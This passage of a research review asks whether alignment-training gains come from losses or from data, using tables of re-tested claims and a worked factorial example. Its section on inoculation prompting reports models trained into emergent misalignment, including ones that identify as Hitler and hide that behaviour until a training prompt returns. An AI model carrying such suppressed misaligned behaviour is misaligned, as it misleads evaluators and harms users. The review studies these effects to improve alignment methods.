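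In the deception results, the best method for Gemma-2-2B closed 82% of the headroom with the ordinary SFT loss. It used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one, and trained the model to correct the false statement and accept the true one. A new loss might have raised the score further, but the large gain did not require one.

A second experiment in the study kept the training method fixed and let an agent change only the data. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, created training sets for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than Qwen3.5-2B. After about 60 hours, its best set had around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on this set scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

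This result is compatible with the one on sycophancy because the settings differ. The Opus checkpoint had already been through supervised training with alignment-relevant data before it was trained on the 2,400 examples. A more capable model may also need only a few examples to bring out behaviour it can already produce, whereas a 2B model may write poor training targets for itself. The agent optimised the audit score directly, which probably gave it an advantage over production training with broader aims. No agent could try another objective on the checkpoint, so the experiment shows that good data was enough for a high score but not that data mattered more than the loss.

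### Curated data against random subsets

A curated dataset often differs from the original in size, source and labels, as well as in which examples it contains. Training on a random subset of the same size and source helps isolate the effect of selection.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. They had Mistral-7B write 54,236 responses, which three copies of a Qwen model scored from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. They kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, or as a bad one if all were at most 4, provided the variance of the scores was below 2.5. A fourth copy made small deductions for flaws. They then trained Mistral with KTO on the remaining 1,871 responses.

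| Training set | Examples | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Agreement with the Qwen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.41 | |
| Random subset | 1,871 | 7.10 | 78.3% |
| No variance rule | 4,297 | 7.24 | 77.5% |
| No variance rule, reduced at random | 1,871 | 7.20 | 80.2% |
| Full filter | 1,871 | 7.50 | 90.7% |

At equal size, the set filtered without the variance rule beats the random subset by 1.9 points, about one standard deviation between runs. The random subset's lead of 78.3% to 77.5% is over a filtered set more than twice as large. The last column is also a poor measure of quality because the labels come from the same family of evaluators that selected the data. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores the answers, the full filter beats the random subset by 0.40. Most of that gap arises because training on the random subset lowered the score by 0.31, while the full filter raised it by only 0.09.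 On Llama-3.1-8B, even the full filter left the score slightly below the untrained model's.

The variance rule's contribution is hard to explain. Three scores between 7 and 10 can have a variance above 2.5 only if two are near one end of that range and the third is near the other, such as 7, 7 and 10. The same applies to scores between 1 and 4. Yet removing the rule more than doubled the dataset, which implies that over half of the responses that passed the other rules had scores split this way, even though the median variance across all responses was zero.

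Yao and colleagues also trained with other losses, which gives an approximate factorial design. The table shows MT-Bench scores.

| Loss | Ordinary UltraFeedback data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 7.25 | 7.50 |
| DPO | 7.08 | 7.35 |
| SimPO | 7.23 | 7.38 |
| ORPO | 7.42 | 7.32 |

The filtered data raised the average score by 0.14 but lowered ORPO's, so whether it helped depended on the loss. Scores differed between losses by up to 0.34 on the ordinary data and up to 0.18 on the filtered data. Mistral also generated the filtered responses itself, so the comparison combines the effect of filtering with that of changing the source of the responses.

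*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studied training for reasoning rather than alignment, found no clear effect from data selection. The researchers ranked 62,562 reasoning examples by structure and kept the top 15,607. The model scored 69.5 with these examples, 69.0 with the same number chosen at random and 69.5 with the full set. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. An earlier comparison had seemed to show that smaller datasets were better, but those datasets came from different versions of the corpus.

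*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random data selection under the same labelling budget during online DPO, where the model writes new responses as it trains. Active selection chose uncertain prompts and pairs with a large gap in DPO's own score. It did not consistently improve win rates over random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. It did make training more stable for the fragile Gemma-2B. With one judge, random selection lowered that model's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The study tested only one active selection method, on models of up to 7B parameters.

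Other methods do beat random selection. On a scale where training on all the data scores 100, *Data-DPO* (2026) reports 93.8 for its selected 5% of the data and 85.1 for a random 5%. The gap was smaller with 10% of the data, where the scores were 94.5 and 92.3. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that good selection could reduce test loss as much as doubling the number of examples would. The improvement was small when the training pool and the target examples came from the same dataset, which suggests that selection helps most when much of the pool is unsuitable for the task.

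Results from small subsets may not carry over to the larger datasets that developers use. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that studies often select about 10,000 examples, while developers' datasets contain 300,000 to millions. When the researchers used published methods to select large datasets from large pools, many of the methods did worse than random selection.

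### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but not the responses or the loss. Developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour during training, then remove it when they use the model. In one example from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training responses are written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed.

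The original experiments controlled for the prompt's wording. Training a model on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which it also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Prompts that described the bad behaviour reduced this effect, while an irrelevant prompt and a similarly worded placebo did not. This is evidence that the prompts worked because of their meaning.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested another explanation in seven setups. If every training example contains the same prompt, the model may tie everything it learns to that prompt, so removing it at test time would weaken good and bad behaviours alike. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed learned behaviours in some setups but strengthened them in the Spanish example. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour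 too. Rewording the prompt thousands of ways usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most setups it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour.

Part of the reported gain therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts. Riché and Warncke could not determine how large that part is, and each of their results used a single random seed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that inoculation prompting deserves some of the original credit. In three 6.9B models, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and inoculation prompts reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which a mismatch between prompts cannot explain.

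Low scores under ordinary prompts can also hide what the model has learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. With one inoculation prompt added during training, none did so in tests without a system prompt, but 90% did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but was 13% under some other test prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produce activations closer to those from the inoculated training prompts. That evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

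Suppressing a bad response may also fail to produce a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested the method on false claims about greatest common divisors, where the model had to reject the claim and give the right answer. Inoculation rarely produced a genuine correction.

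## How often has credit moved from the objective to the data?

Credit moved from the objective to the data in two of the 17 re-tested claims below. It moved to a template, tuning or a weak baseline in three others, and stayed with the objective in four. The remaining eight are mixed or unresolved. No one appears to have published a full count of such shifts in alignment research, so these figures come from individual re-tests. They are a poor guide to alignment methods in general, because researchers did not choose the claims at random.

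### Seventeen re-tested claims

A claim enters the tally if someone credited a gain to an objective or a feedback signal, and if an experiment then varied one part of the pipeline separately. The experiment can come from the original authors, and several re-tests of one claim share a row. The verdicts follow these rules:

- **Data:** new data with a plainer objective reproduces more than half of the gain.
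- **Template or preprocessing; tuning or baseline:** correcting that part removes more than half of the gain. Errors of measurement count as baseline problems.
- **Objective:** more than half of the lead over a rival objective survives when both have the same data, or the same freedom to choose it.
- **Mixed:** the results point both ways, or a different objective does about as well as the credited one.
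- **Unresolved:** the experiments cannot separate the causes.

The data rule is deliberately strict. An experiment must vary the data to meet it, so simplifying the objective while keeping the data fixed does not count.

Two more papers re-tested preference losses. *PORT* (2024) tuned DPO and three variants separately on school maths problems. DPO scored 58.9%, ahead of IPO (56.4%), ORPO (55.4%) and KTO (54.6%). In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, only a length-normalised version of DPO improved on the base checkpoint. It scored 56.1, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO, but the two runs used different learning rates, so tuning could explain the difference.

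| Area | Claim | Re-test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | The CCS loss finds truth without labels | Simpler objectives on the same pairs | Mixed |
| Reward models | Scaling the loss by preference strength helps | Another loss using the same strength labels | Mixed |
| Reward models | Modified losses improve a 27B model | Average over more benchmarks | Tuning or baseline |
| Reward models | The learned reward produces RLHF's gain | A reward for length alone | Mixed |
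| Reward models | ODIN's loss reduces length bias | Ordinary loss on the same pairs | Objective |
| Reward models | VRM's design raises accuracy | Changes to one loss term | Unresolved |
| Preference losses | Newer losses beat DPO | Separate tuning for each loss | Tuning or baseline |
| Preference losses | Pairwise losses beat pointwise ones | Same data, separate tuning | Objective |
| Preference losses | PPO beats DPO | Same labelled pairs, but PPO adds fresh responses | Unresolved |
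| Preference losses | DPO improves on SFT | SFT on the best responses | Mixed |
| Preference losses | Length normalisation improves DPO | Runs at different learning rates | Unresolved |
| Reinforcement learning | AI feedback improves chat models | SFT on a stronger teacher's responses | Data |
| Reinforcement learning | RL causes less forgetting than SFT | SFT on an RL-trained model's responses | Data |
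| Reinforcement learning | Correct rewards raise Qwen's maths scores | A better prompt before training | Template |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards unrelated to correctness raise maths scores | Other models and new problems | Unresolved |
| Steering | A trained vector beats the mean difference | Same 144 examples | Objective |
| Agents' search for methods | A KL term beats SFT alone on sycophancy | Same freedom to choose data | Objective |

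The counts by area are:

| Area | Data | Template | Tuning or baseline | Objective | Mixed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Preference losses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents' search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

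Both cases in which credit moved from the objective to the data come from reinforcement learning, where researchers can easily replace the source of the responses and run plain SFT on the new ones. There are no such cases in probing, largely because the CCS loss requires pairs.

A different coder could reach different totals. Someone who accepted the results of simpler alternatives to CCS as proof of a data effect, and gave most weight to the AlpacaEval result for SFT on the best responses, would credit the data in four cases instead of two.

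The tally leaves out claims in which no objective was ever credited. Inoculation prompting is one example, since its inventors credited the wording of the training prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is harder to classify. Its theory was that selecting training examples by score changes a model's alignment, but training without selection worked about as well or better. The researchers instead credit the way their labelling process shifted the distribution of examples. Selection and labelling are both data construction, so the credit moved from one data choice to another.

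### Why the tally is not a rate

Choosing methods to re-test because they look doubtful is a sensible use of researchers' limited time, but it inflates the failure rate among re-tested methods. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, from a group that replicates safety papers, lists two such selection criteria: whether other critical research depends on a paper, and whether the paper seems "unlikely to replicate or generalize".

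Suppose that 20 of 100 methods owe their gains to data. If researchers re-test ten of those 20 and only five of the other 80, credit will move from the objective to the data in 67% of the re-tests, even though data explains the gains of only 20% of the methods. Publication can widen this gap, because a researcher who tries and fails to show that data explains a new objective's gains has little to publish.

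Most methods get no independent re-test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes independent replications as uncommon in mainstream AI and the incentives to refute published results as weak. Li's software alone implements 51 post-training algorithms, three times as many as there are claims in the tally.

The verdicts also correlate with who ran the experiment. All four verdicts for the objective come from researchers testing their own claims, while four of the five against it come from researchers testing someone else's. The exception is the work on forgetting. Researchers may design comparisons that favour their own methods, or outsiders may mostly test weak claims. Seventeen cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and both are probably true to some extent.

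Re-tests can be wrong too. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of DPO settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings did not transfer between datasets. Validation loss, the usual quick guide, only weakly predicted which settings would do best on benchmarks. A re-tester who borrows settings from another dataset could therefore make an effective loss look useless. Poorly tuned baselines can also exaggerate the gains reported in original papers. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) warns that earlier work may have reported weak baselines because researchers underestimated how much tuning matters.

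### Counting claims, methods or comparisons

The row on newer losses combines many experiments, and splitting it up changes the totals considerably. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested seven alternatives to DPO, the *PORT* comparison tested three, and Li tested 19. Li's comparisons were too imprecise to settle much, so they count as unresolved when they stand alone.

| What counts as one case | Cases | Data | Tuning or baseline | Unresolved |
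|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim | 17 | 2 (12%) | 2 (12%) | 4 (24%) |
| As above, but each of Gorbatovski's seven rivals separately | 23 | 2 (9%) | 8 (35%) | 4 (17%) |
| As above, but all 29 comparisons with DPO separately | 45 | 2 (4%) | 11 (24%) | 23 (51%) |

Counting papers instead of rows would change the tally. Gorbatovski and colleagues' paper supplies two rows with opposite verdicts, which would merge into one mixed result. The tally omits the critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu because they did not re-run any experiments. If a count of papers included their evidence, it would gain several baseline cases.

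Among the nine claims that were not mixed or unresolved, credit moved away from the objective in five (56%) and to the data in two (22%). These counts better support the claim that objectives often get too much credit than the claim that the data usually deserve that credit.

### Rates in other parts of machine learning

Li compares the result for DPO variants with an older result for generative adversarial networks (GANs), and suggests that most changes to a loss may fail in this way. A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets. Two of the losses came from the original 2014 paper and five were newer. They used nearly the same network throughout, tried 100 random settings for each loss on each dataset, and retrained the best version 50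 times. They found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the better of the two originals. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) also concludes that the same loss is stable enough across datasets and settings.

The detailed scores are kinder to the new losses than that summary. On the study's measure of image quality, where lower is better, one newer loss, WGAN, had a better average than the original on all four datasets:

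| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |

The MNIST gap is well within the variation between runs, but the CelebA gap is not. A related loss scored 30.0 on CelebA. The objective mattered for CelebA, even though most of the new losses did not improve results in general.

Metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together, shows a similar pattern. Papers in this field often reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 13 losses on three datasets, and also tested one of those losses with a rule for picking informative pairs. They gave every method the same network, 50 rounds of tuning on validation data and ten final runs. Under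 these conditions, the old and new losses performed similarly.

Musgrave and colleagues report that the gains were inflated because some papers gave the new method a stronger network than the methods it was compared with, many tuned on the test set, and most copied low scores for the old losses instead of re-running the experiments.

The failure rate in their results also depends heavily on how failures are counted. Twelve of the 14 methods are newer than 2006. Judged by how often an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, none of the 12 beats the contrastive loss on all three datasets, so the failure rate is 100% if a method must win on all three. Nine of them win on at least one dataset, so the rate is 25% if one win is enough. Counted by individual comparisons, the newer methods win 17 of 36, a failure rate of 53%. On a second accuracy measure, one of the 12 does beat the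 contrastive loss on all three datasets.

Recommender systems research has had a systematic search of its literature, which alignment lacks. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) went through four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 relevant papers on deep learning methods, seven of which they could reproduce. Once tuned, simple methods such as recommending what similar users liked often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method.

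Simple methods could beat six of the seven reproducible papers (86%), which is 33% of all 18 papers. If they could also beat the 11 papers that nobody could reproduce, the rate would be 94%. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reports that simple methods can outperform 11 of 12 reproducible ones.

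### A factorial test of PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) has the best design of the group and is the closest to alignment practice, since it tests PPO, the algorithm common in RLHF. PPO began as a refinement of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Many researchers credited PPO's better results to clipping, its simpler way of limiting updates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine further changes in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. They then ran PPO and TRPO with and without such changes on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, training at least 80 agents for each score.

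| Task | TRPO | TRPO with code changes | PPO without them | PPO | Share of PPO's lead from code changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2791 | 3050 | 2735 | 3292 | 52% |
| Hopper | 2043 | 2466 | 2142 | 2513 | 90% |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1030 | 674 | 806 | 202% |

The last column divides TRPO's improvement from the code changes by PPO's original lead over TRPO. By that measure, the code changes account for at least half of the lead on every task. Without them, PPO's update rule accounts for at most 40% of the lead, and on Walker2d it scores slightly below TRPO.

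On Walker2d and Humanoid, the confidence intervals for PPO and TRPO with the code changes do not overlap, so Engstrom and colleagues go too far in concluding that the algorithm has no significant effect once the code changes are equal. The changes also help the two algorithms by very different amounts, adding 557 points to PPO and 259 to TRPO on Walker2d, but 132 to PPO and 444 to TRPO on Humanoid. Some of TRPO's Humanoid score may reflect extra tuning, because the researchers searched for the best combination of changes for TRPO but used the standard one for PPO.

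### Automatically built baselines

All of these re-tests took experts a lot of work. In October 2026, Ellington, Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this work instead, in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that each proposed a deep learning method in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals, and asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task. Each attempt was a single script that could run for up to 30 minutes without a GPU or pretrained weights. They made five attempts per task and used the median score.

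The baselines matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 36 tasks. They recovered a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% of the gap between a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the average, and the published model. Ellington and colleagues chose the tasks without looking at any baseline results, so they did not favour doubtful papers, but they could only use papers with public data.

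The 95.5% is the share of the models' gains over a trivial predictor that the baselines recover, so it overstates how much of each model's improvement over earlier methods the baselines match. The count of 12 ties and wins does not depend on the choice of reference.

Some of these baselines are also not very simple. The model could train neural networks, and 47 of its 157 successful scripts used PyTorch, a neural network library. The task documentation usually stated the score to beat. Ellington and colleagues compared their results with published scores and did not rerun the original models, so some differences may come from how they reconstructed the tasks.

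### A strong baseline is not a data effect

If a baseline ties with a new method, the new part was unnecessary on that test, but the tie doesn't show that the data produced the score. None of these five papers traced a gain to better training data, because both methods learned from the same data in most of their comparisons.

The studies found that the main cause was the tuning budget for GANs and weak baselines for recommender systems. Four of the nine changes in the PPO code preprocess rewards or observations by rescaling or clipping them. Most of the others change the network or its optimiser, and one changes a loss.

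Metric learning comes closest to a data effect, but the data affected the baseline rather than the new methods. The old loss looked weak partly because of how its training pairs were constructed. The low scores that papers kept copying seem to come from an implementation that sampled only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. For a batch of 32 images, that means 16 pairs out of a possible 496.

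Ellington and colleagues varied the data in a smaller experiment on nine tasks. The median baseline recovered 88% of the gap with the full paper and dataset, 62% with no paper text and a tenth of the training examples, and 17% with no training data. With so few tasks, the drop from 88% to 62% was not statistically significant. The baselines clearly needed data, but the published models had the same data, so this dependence cannot explain why those models beat the earlier methods in their own papers.

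## Why do researchers credit losses more readily than datasets?

Machine learning papers tend to promote new techniques, and practitioners report that data work brings little recognition. Both could lead people to credit a loss for a gain that came from the data. But no one appears to have run the most direct test, which would involve showing reviewers two versions of one paper, with the same gain credited to a loss in one and to a dataset in the other. The available evidence comes from interviews, position papers and conference statistics, nearly all of it about machine learning in general rather than alignment.

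### The reception of CCS

Emmons wrote in 2023 that academic machine learning undervalues contributions like contrast pairs compared with new losses. In his discussions, other researchers had repeatedly explained CCS by its loss and almost never mentioned the pairs. This is one person's recollection, with no count, but it is first-hand evidence that researchers misread CCS.

Burns and colleagues published the simpler methods' scores beside their own and wrote in their introduction that the top principal component can often find the truth direction. Readers were therefore partly responsible for the misreading. The presentation may also have contributed, since the paper gave the loss its own equation but mentioned the need for mean subtraction in a footnote.

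Emmons later offered three reasons, labelled as speculation, why CCS attracted so much attention. It came out soon after a report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to reveal what it knows), when that problem was new and exciting. Interpretability, the study of models' internals, was arguably the leading direction in alignment research at the time. And the paper defined "truth" mathematically and explained the definition clearly, so people wanted the method to work. The first two reasons would have drawn readers whichever part of the method mattered, so only the third explains why they would remember the loss.

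Another, more innocent explanation is that researchers confuse what is new in a method with what makes it work. Emmons pointed out that the paired differences in CCS had a precedent. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by applying principal component analysis to the differences between ten pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he". It is therefore reasonable to call the loss the new part of CCS, but a mistake to credit it for that reason with making CCS work.

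### Technical novelty and the standing of data work

Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the CCS paper, and Zachary Lipton argue in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that peer review rewards technical novelty, so authors emphasise complex models even when the improvement came from preprocessing, tuning or a better formulation of the problem. Their main example is work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning. Once tuned, the LSTM, a design from 1997, topped the leaderboard.

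That example shows misplaced credit, but the gains came from tuning rather than data. The evidence about reviewers is weaker. Lipton recalls an experienced postdoc's advice that an early paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of technical depth. If that is right, a new loss has an advantage over a new way of filtering examples, which may need no equations. Lipton and Steinhardt also speculate that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand new architectures.

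Highly cited papers emphasise new techniques. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most-cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences for the qualities that authors presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and novelty in 77%. Authors mostly claimed novelty for a method or a theoretical result, and very few promoted their papers for applying an existing method to a new domain. They also rarely criticised the datasets they used.

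The emphasis on technical novelty could favour losses over datasets, though the emphasis on performance shouldn't, since a higher score counts equally whether it comes from a loss or a dataset. But Birhane and colleagues had no comparison group of rarely cited papers, so their figures can't show that these emphases led to citations. Their sample also ends in 2019, before most of the alignment methods at issue existed.

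The best evidence on data work comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of 53 people who applied AI in areas such as healthcare, farming and road safety. Of these, 23 were based in or worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. They described model work as the route to prestige and better jobs, partly because it led to publications and citations. Improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded, and clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good collection and labelling. AI courses reinforced this pattern by using clean, ready-made datasets.

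In the same interviews, 92% of participants reported at least one "data cascade", meaning a data problem that caused further problems later in a project. This figure does not show that the low status of data work caused the cascades, and some began with something as simple as wind moving a camera. Only nine participants worked in academia, and none of the listed fields was alignment. The study also contrasts data with models in general, so applying it to loss functions requires an additional inference.

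Cost is another explanation, though a conjectural one. A researcher can write a new preference loss in a few lines and test it on a public dataset, whereas new preference data requires annotators or many calls to a strong model. The dozens of DPO variants might therefore reflect small research groups' budgets as much as their regard for new losses.

### Do reviewers prefer new methods?

*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) observes that "novel" appears in nearly every call for papers, rarely with a precise definition, and suggests that people mostly take it to mean a new algorithm or model. One exception was the applied track of KDD, a data-mining conference, which explicitly invited papers offering insights into data.

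In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately, which allows a partial test of whether reviewers mainly reward new techniques. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, selected papers whose reviewers largely agreed, then took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated on each measure. Highly rated papers were accepted and low-rated papers rejected in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. If reviewers mainly rewarded new techniques, one would expect technical novelty to track acceptance more closely than empirical novelty does.

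This is only weak evidence against a preference for new techniques, because the difference is about seven papers, the samples contain only extreme cases, and the ratings also seem to measure general quality. Liu and Zhai found one automated judge whose scores correlated with the technical-novelty ratings at 0.69. When they replaced its summary of related work with the summary for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The judge could predict what reviewers called novelty, evidently without comparing the paper with earlier work.

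Acceptance rates do not show an obvious penalty for dataset papers either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, analysed 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Submissions in the datasets and benchmarks area grew by 459% between 2024 and 2026, while their acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points. The rate for the whole conference fell by 3.7 points between 2025 and 2026 alone, so dataset papers do not seem to have fared unusually badly as their numbers grew.

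A topic's popularity may matter more. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, such as using language models as judges, with ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. In 2026 the groups had similar median review scores (4.29 and 4.22), but the acceptance rate was 32.5% for the fast-growing topics and 24.6% for the established ones. The data are observational, and the fast-growing topics may have attracted papers that were better in ways not reflected in the scores. Still, the pattern fits Emmons's suggestion that CCS benefited from its timing.

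ACL (2023), a large conference on language processing, tried to treat different types of contribution fairly. Its review form listed new data resources and reproduction studies among the welcome contributions, and the organisers matched reviewers to papers by type of contribution. ACL reports that 85% of reviews came from people who had expressed interest in the type they were reviewing. Most of the less common types had higher acceptance rates than ordinary engineering papers. The rate was 46.7% for engineering experiments, 49.3% for papers that contributed data resources, and 66.3% for reproduction studies, which made up only 2% of submissions.

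The advantage for data resources was not statistically significant, but there was clearly no large penalty. The organisers changed the guidance and the matching at the same time, so the result does not show how data resources would have fared under ordinary reviewing. *Position* (2026), which proposes credits that reviewers could earn and spend across conferences, argues that guidance without incentives is unlikely to improve reviewing. Some old habits also persisted at ACL, where authors' most frequent complaint, raised against 5.4% of reviews, was that reviewers had relied on shortcuts such as "not novel" or "too simple".

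A separate track for datasets is a more common remedy. NeurIPS introduced one in 2021, and *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes it as an attempt to correct the low value placed on data work. The clearest measured difference is in documentation. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined 232 dataset papers from the track and found that 65% discussed the limits of generalising from their data, compared with 8% of papers in data journals. Better documentation is little evidence of higher prestige, however. At ACL, data-resource papers had almost the same acceptance rate inside the dedicated track (48.4%) as outside it (49.5%).

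Dataset tracks also do not address the problem that CCS illustrates, because its contrast pairs were part of a method, and papers that introduce methods go to the main track. There, authors must decide which part of the method to emphasise. Some reviewers challenge that emphasis by asking for ablations. *AblationBench* (2025) searched about 89,100 ICLR reviews for such requests and used them to build a test of automated ablation planning. A request helps only if readers notice the results, and the CCS paper already included the comparison.

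### The case for valuing objectives

It can be reasonable to focus on objectives even when their first gains are small. An objective is short enough to state in full, so other researchers can work out its consequences before running any experiments. Farquhar and colleagues proved from the formula alone that the CCS loss cannot identify truth by itself. A similar proof about a collection of film reviews would have required a theory of how the model represents them.

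An early test can also understate how well an objective can work. Lambert says DPO had little influence until developers found a lower learning rate. Similarly, a reader could have dismissed the CCS loss because of the original table, but the loss had a clear lead when Schouten and Bloem read the activations one token later.

A dataset that helps in one setting may not help in another. One clean-energy team that Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed trained a model on satellite data from the northeastern United States, then could not apply it to the intended location, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. In alignment, Yao and colleagues' filtered responses improved results with some losses but not with ORPO.

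But objectives do not transfer freely either. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO settings that worked well on one dataset did not work well on another. Some data work also transfers well. Djuhera and colleagues' mixture beat the best existing dataset on all eight models they trained. Contrast pairs are even more portable because they are a recipe for making examples rather than a fixed set, and researchers now use them to build steering vectors as well as probes. Portability is therefore a good reason to prefer reusable ideas to one-off datasets, but not to overlook the contrast pairs in CCS.

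Ablations can also delay publication. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that the breakthrough paper on classifying ImageNet photographs had no ablations, although it combined several techniques, some of which later proved unnecessary. The results were so significant, and the experiments so expensive, that ablations were perhaps not worth the delay. Strict standards might also keep unusual ideas out of print. Lipton and Steinhardt respond that careful tests often take only a few extra days. This is plausible for probes, which researchers can retrain quickly on stored activations, but much less so for preference training, where a well-tuned comparison like Gorbatovski and colleagues' needs far more computing time.

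## Which experiments would separate the causes?

Researchers can separate the objective's contribution from the data's by testing each change alone and both together, with enough repeat runs to tell real differences from chance. The usual ablation table, which removes one part at a time from the finished method, provides less information and is misleading when the parts interact.

If two parts of a method do the same job, removing either one changes little because the other still does it, so both look useless. If the two parts work only in combination, removing either one loses the whole gain, and an ablation table counts the same gain twice.

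### A worked example

An invented method changes both the objective and the data, and its authors have run every combination.

| | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60 | 61 |
| New data | 68 | 71 |

The full gain is 11 points. Added to the old method alone, the new objective gives 1 point and the new data gives 8, which leaves 2 points unexplained. Removed from the finished method, the objective costs 3 points and the data costs 10, which is 2 points too many. The interaction accounts for the discrepancy in both cases:

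$$71 - 68 - 61 + 60 = 2$$

We can divide the 11 points between the objective and the data by averaging each change's gain over the two possible orders. The new objective adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 2. The new data adds 8 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 9.

$$\text{objective} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(61-60)+(71-68)\big] = 2 \qquad \text{data} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(68-60)+(71-61)\big] = 9$$

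This average is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It splits the interaction equally between the two parts, so the credits add up to the full gain.

The equal split is a convention. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) uses the same averages to study how a model responds to changed inputs and shuffled tokens, and warns that the averages do not divide a result into independent mechanisms. They are also the wrong numbers for some decisions, since a developer who already has the new data would gain 3 points from the new objective, not the average of 2.

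### Telling the effects from chance

Suppose each score in the example is the mean of five runs with different seeds, and runs in the same cell have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each mean then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.9. The interaction combines four means, so its standard error is twice as large.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
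| Interaction | 2 | 1.8 | −1.8 to 5.8 |
| Objective's credit | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| Data's credit | 9 | 0.9 | 7.1 to 10.9 |
| Data's credit minus objective's | 7 | 1.3 | 4.3 to 9.7 |

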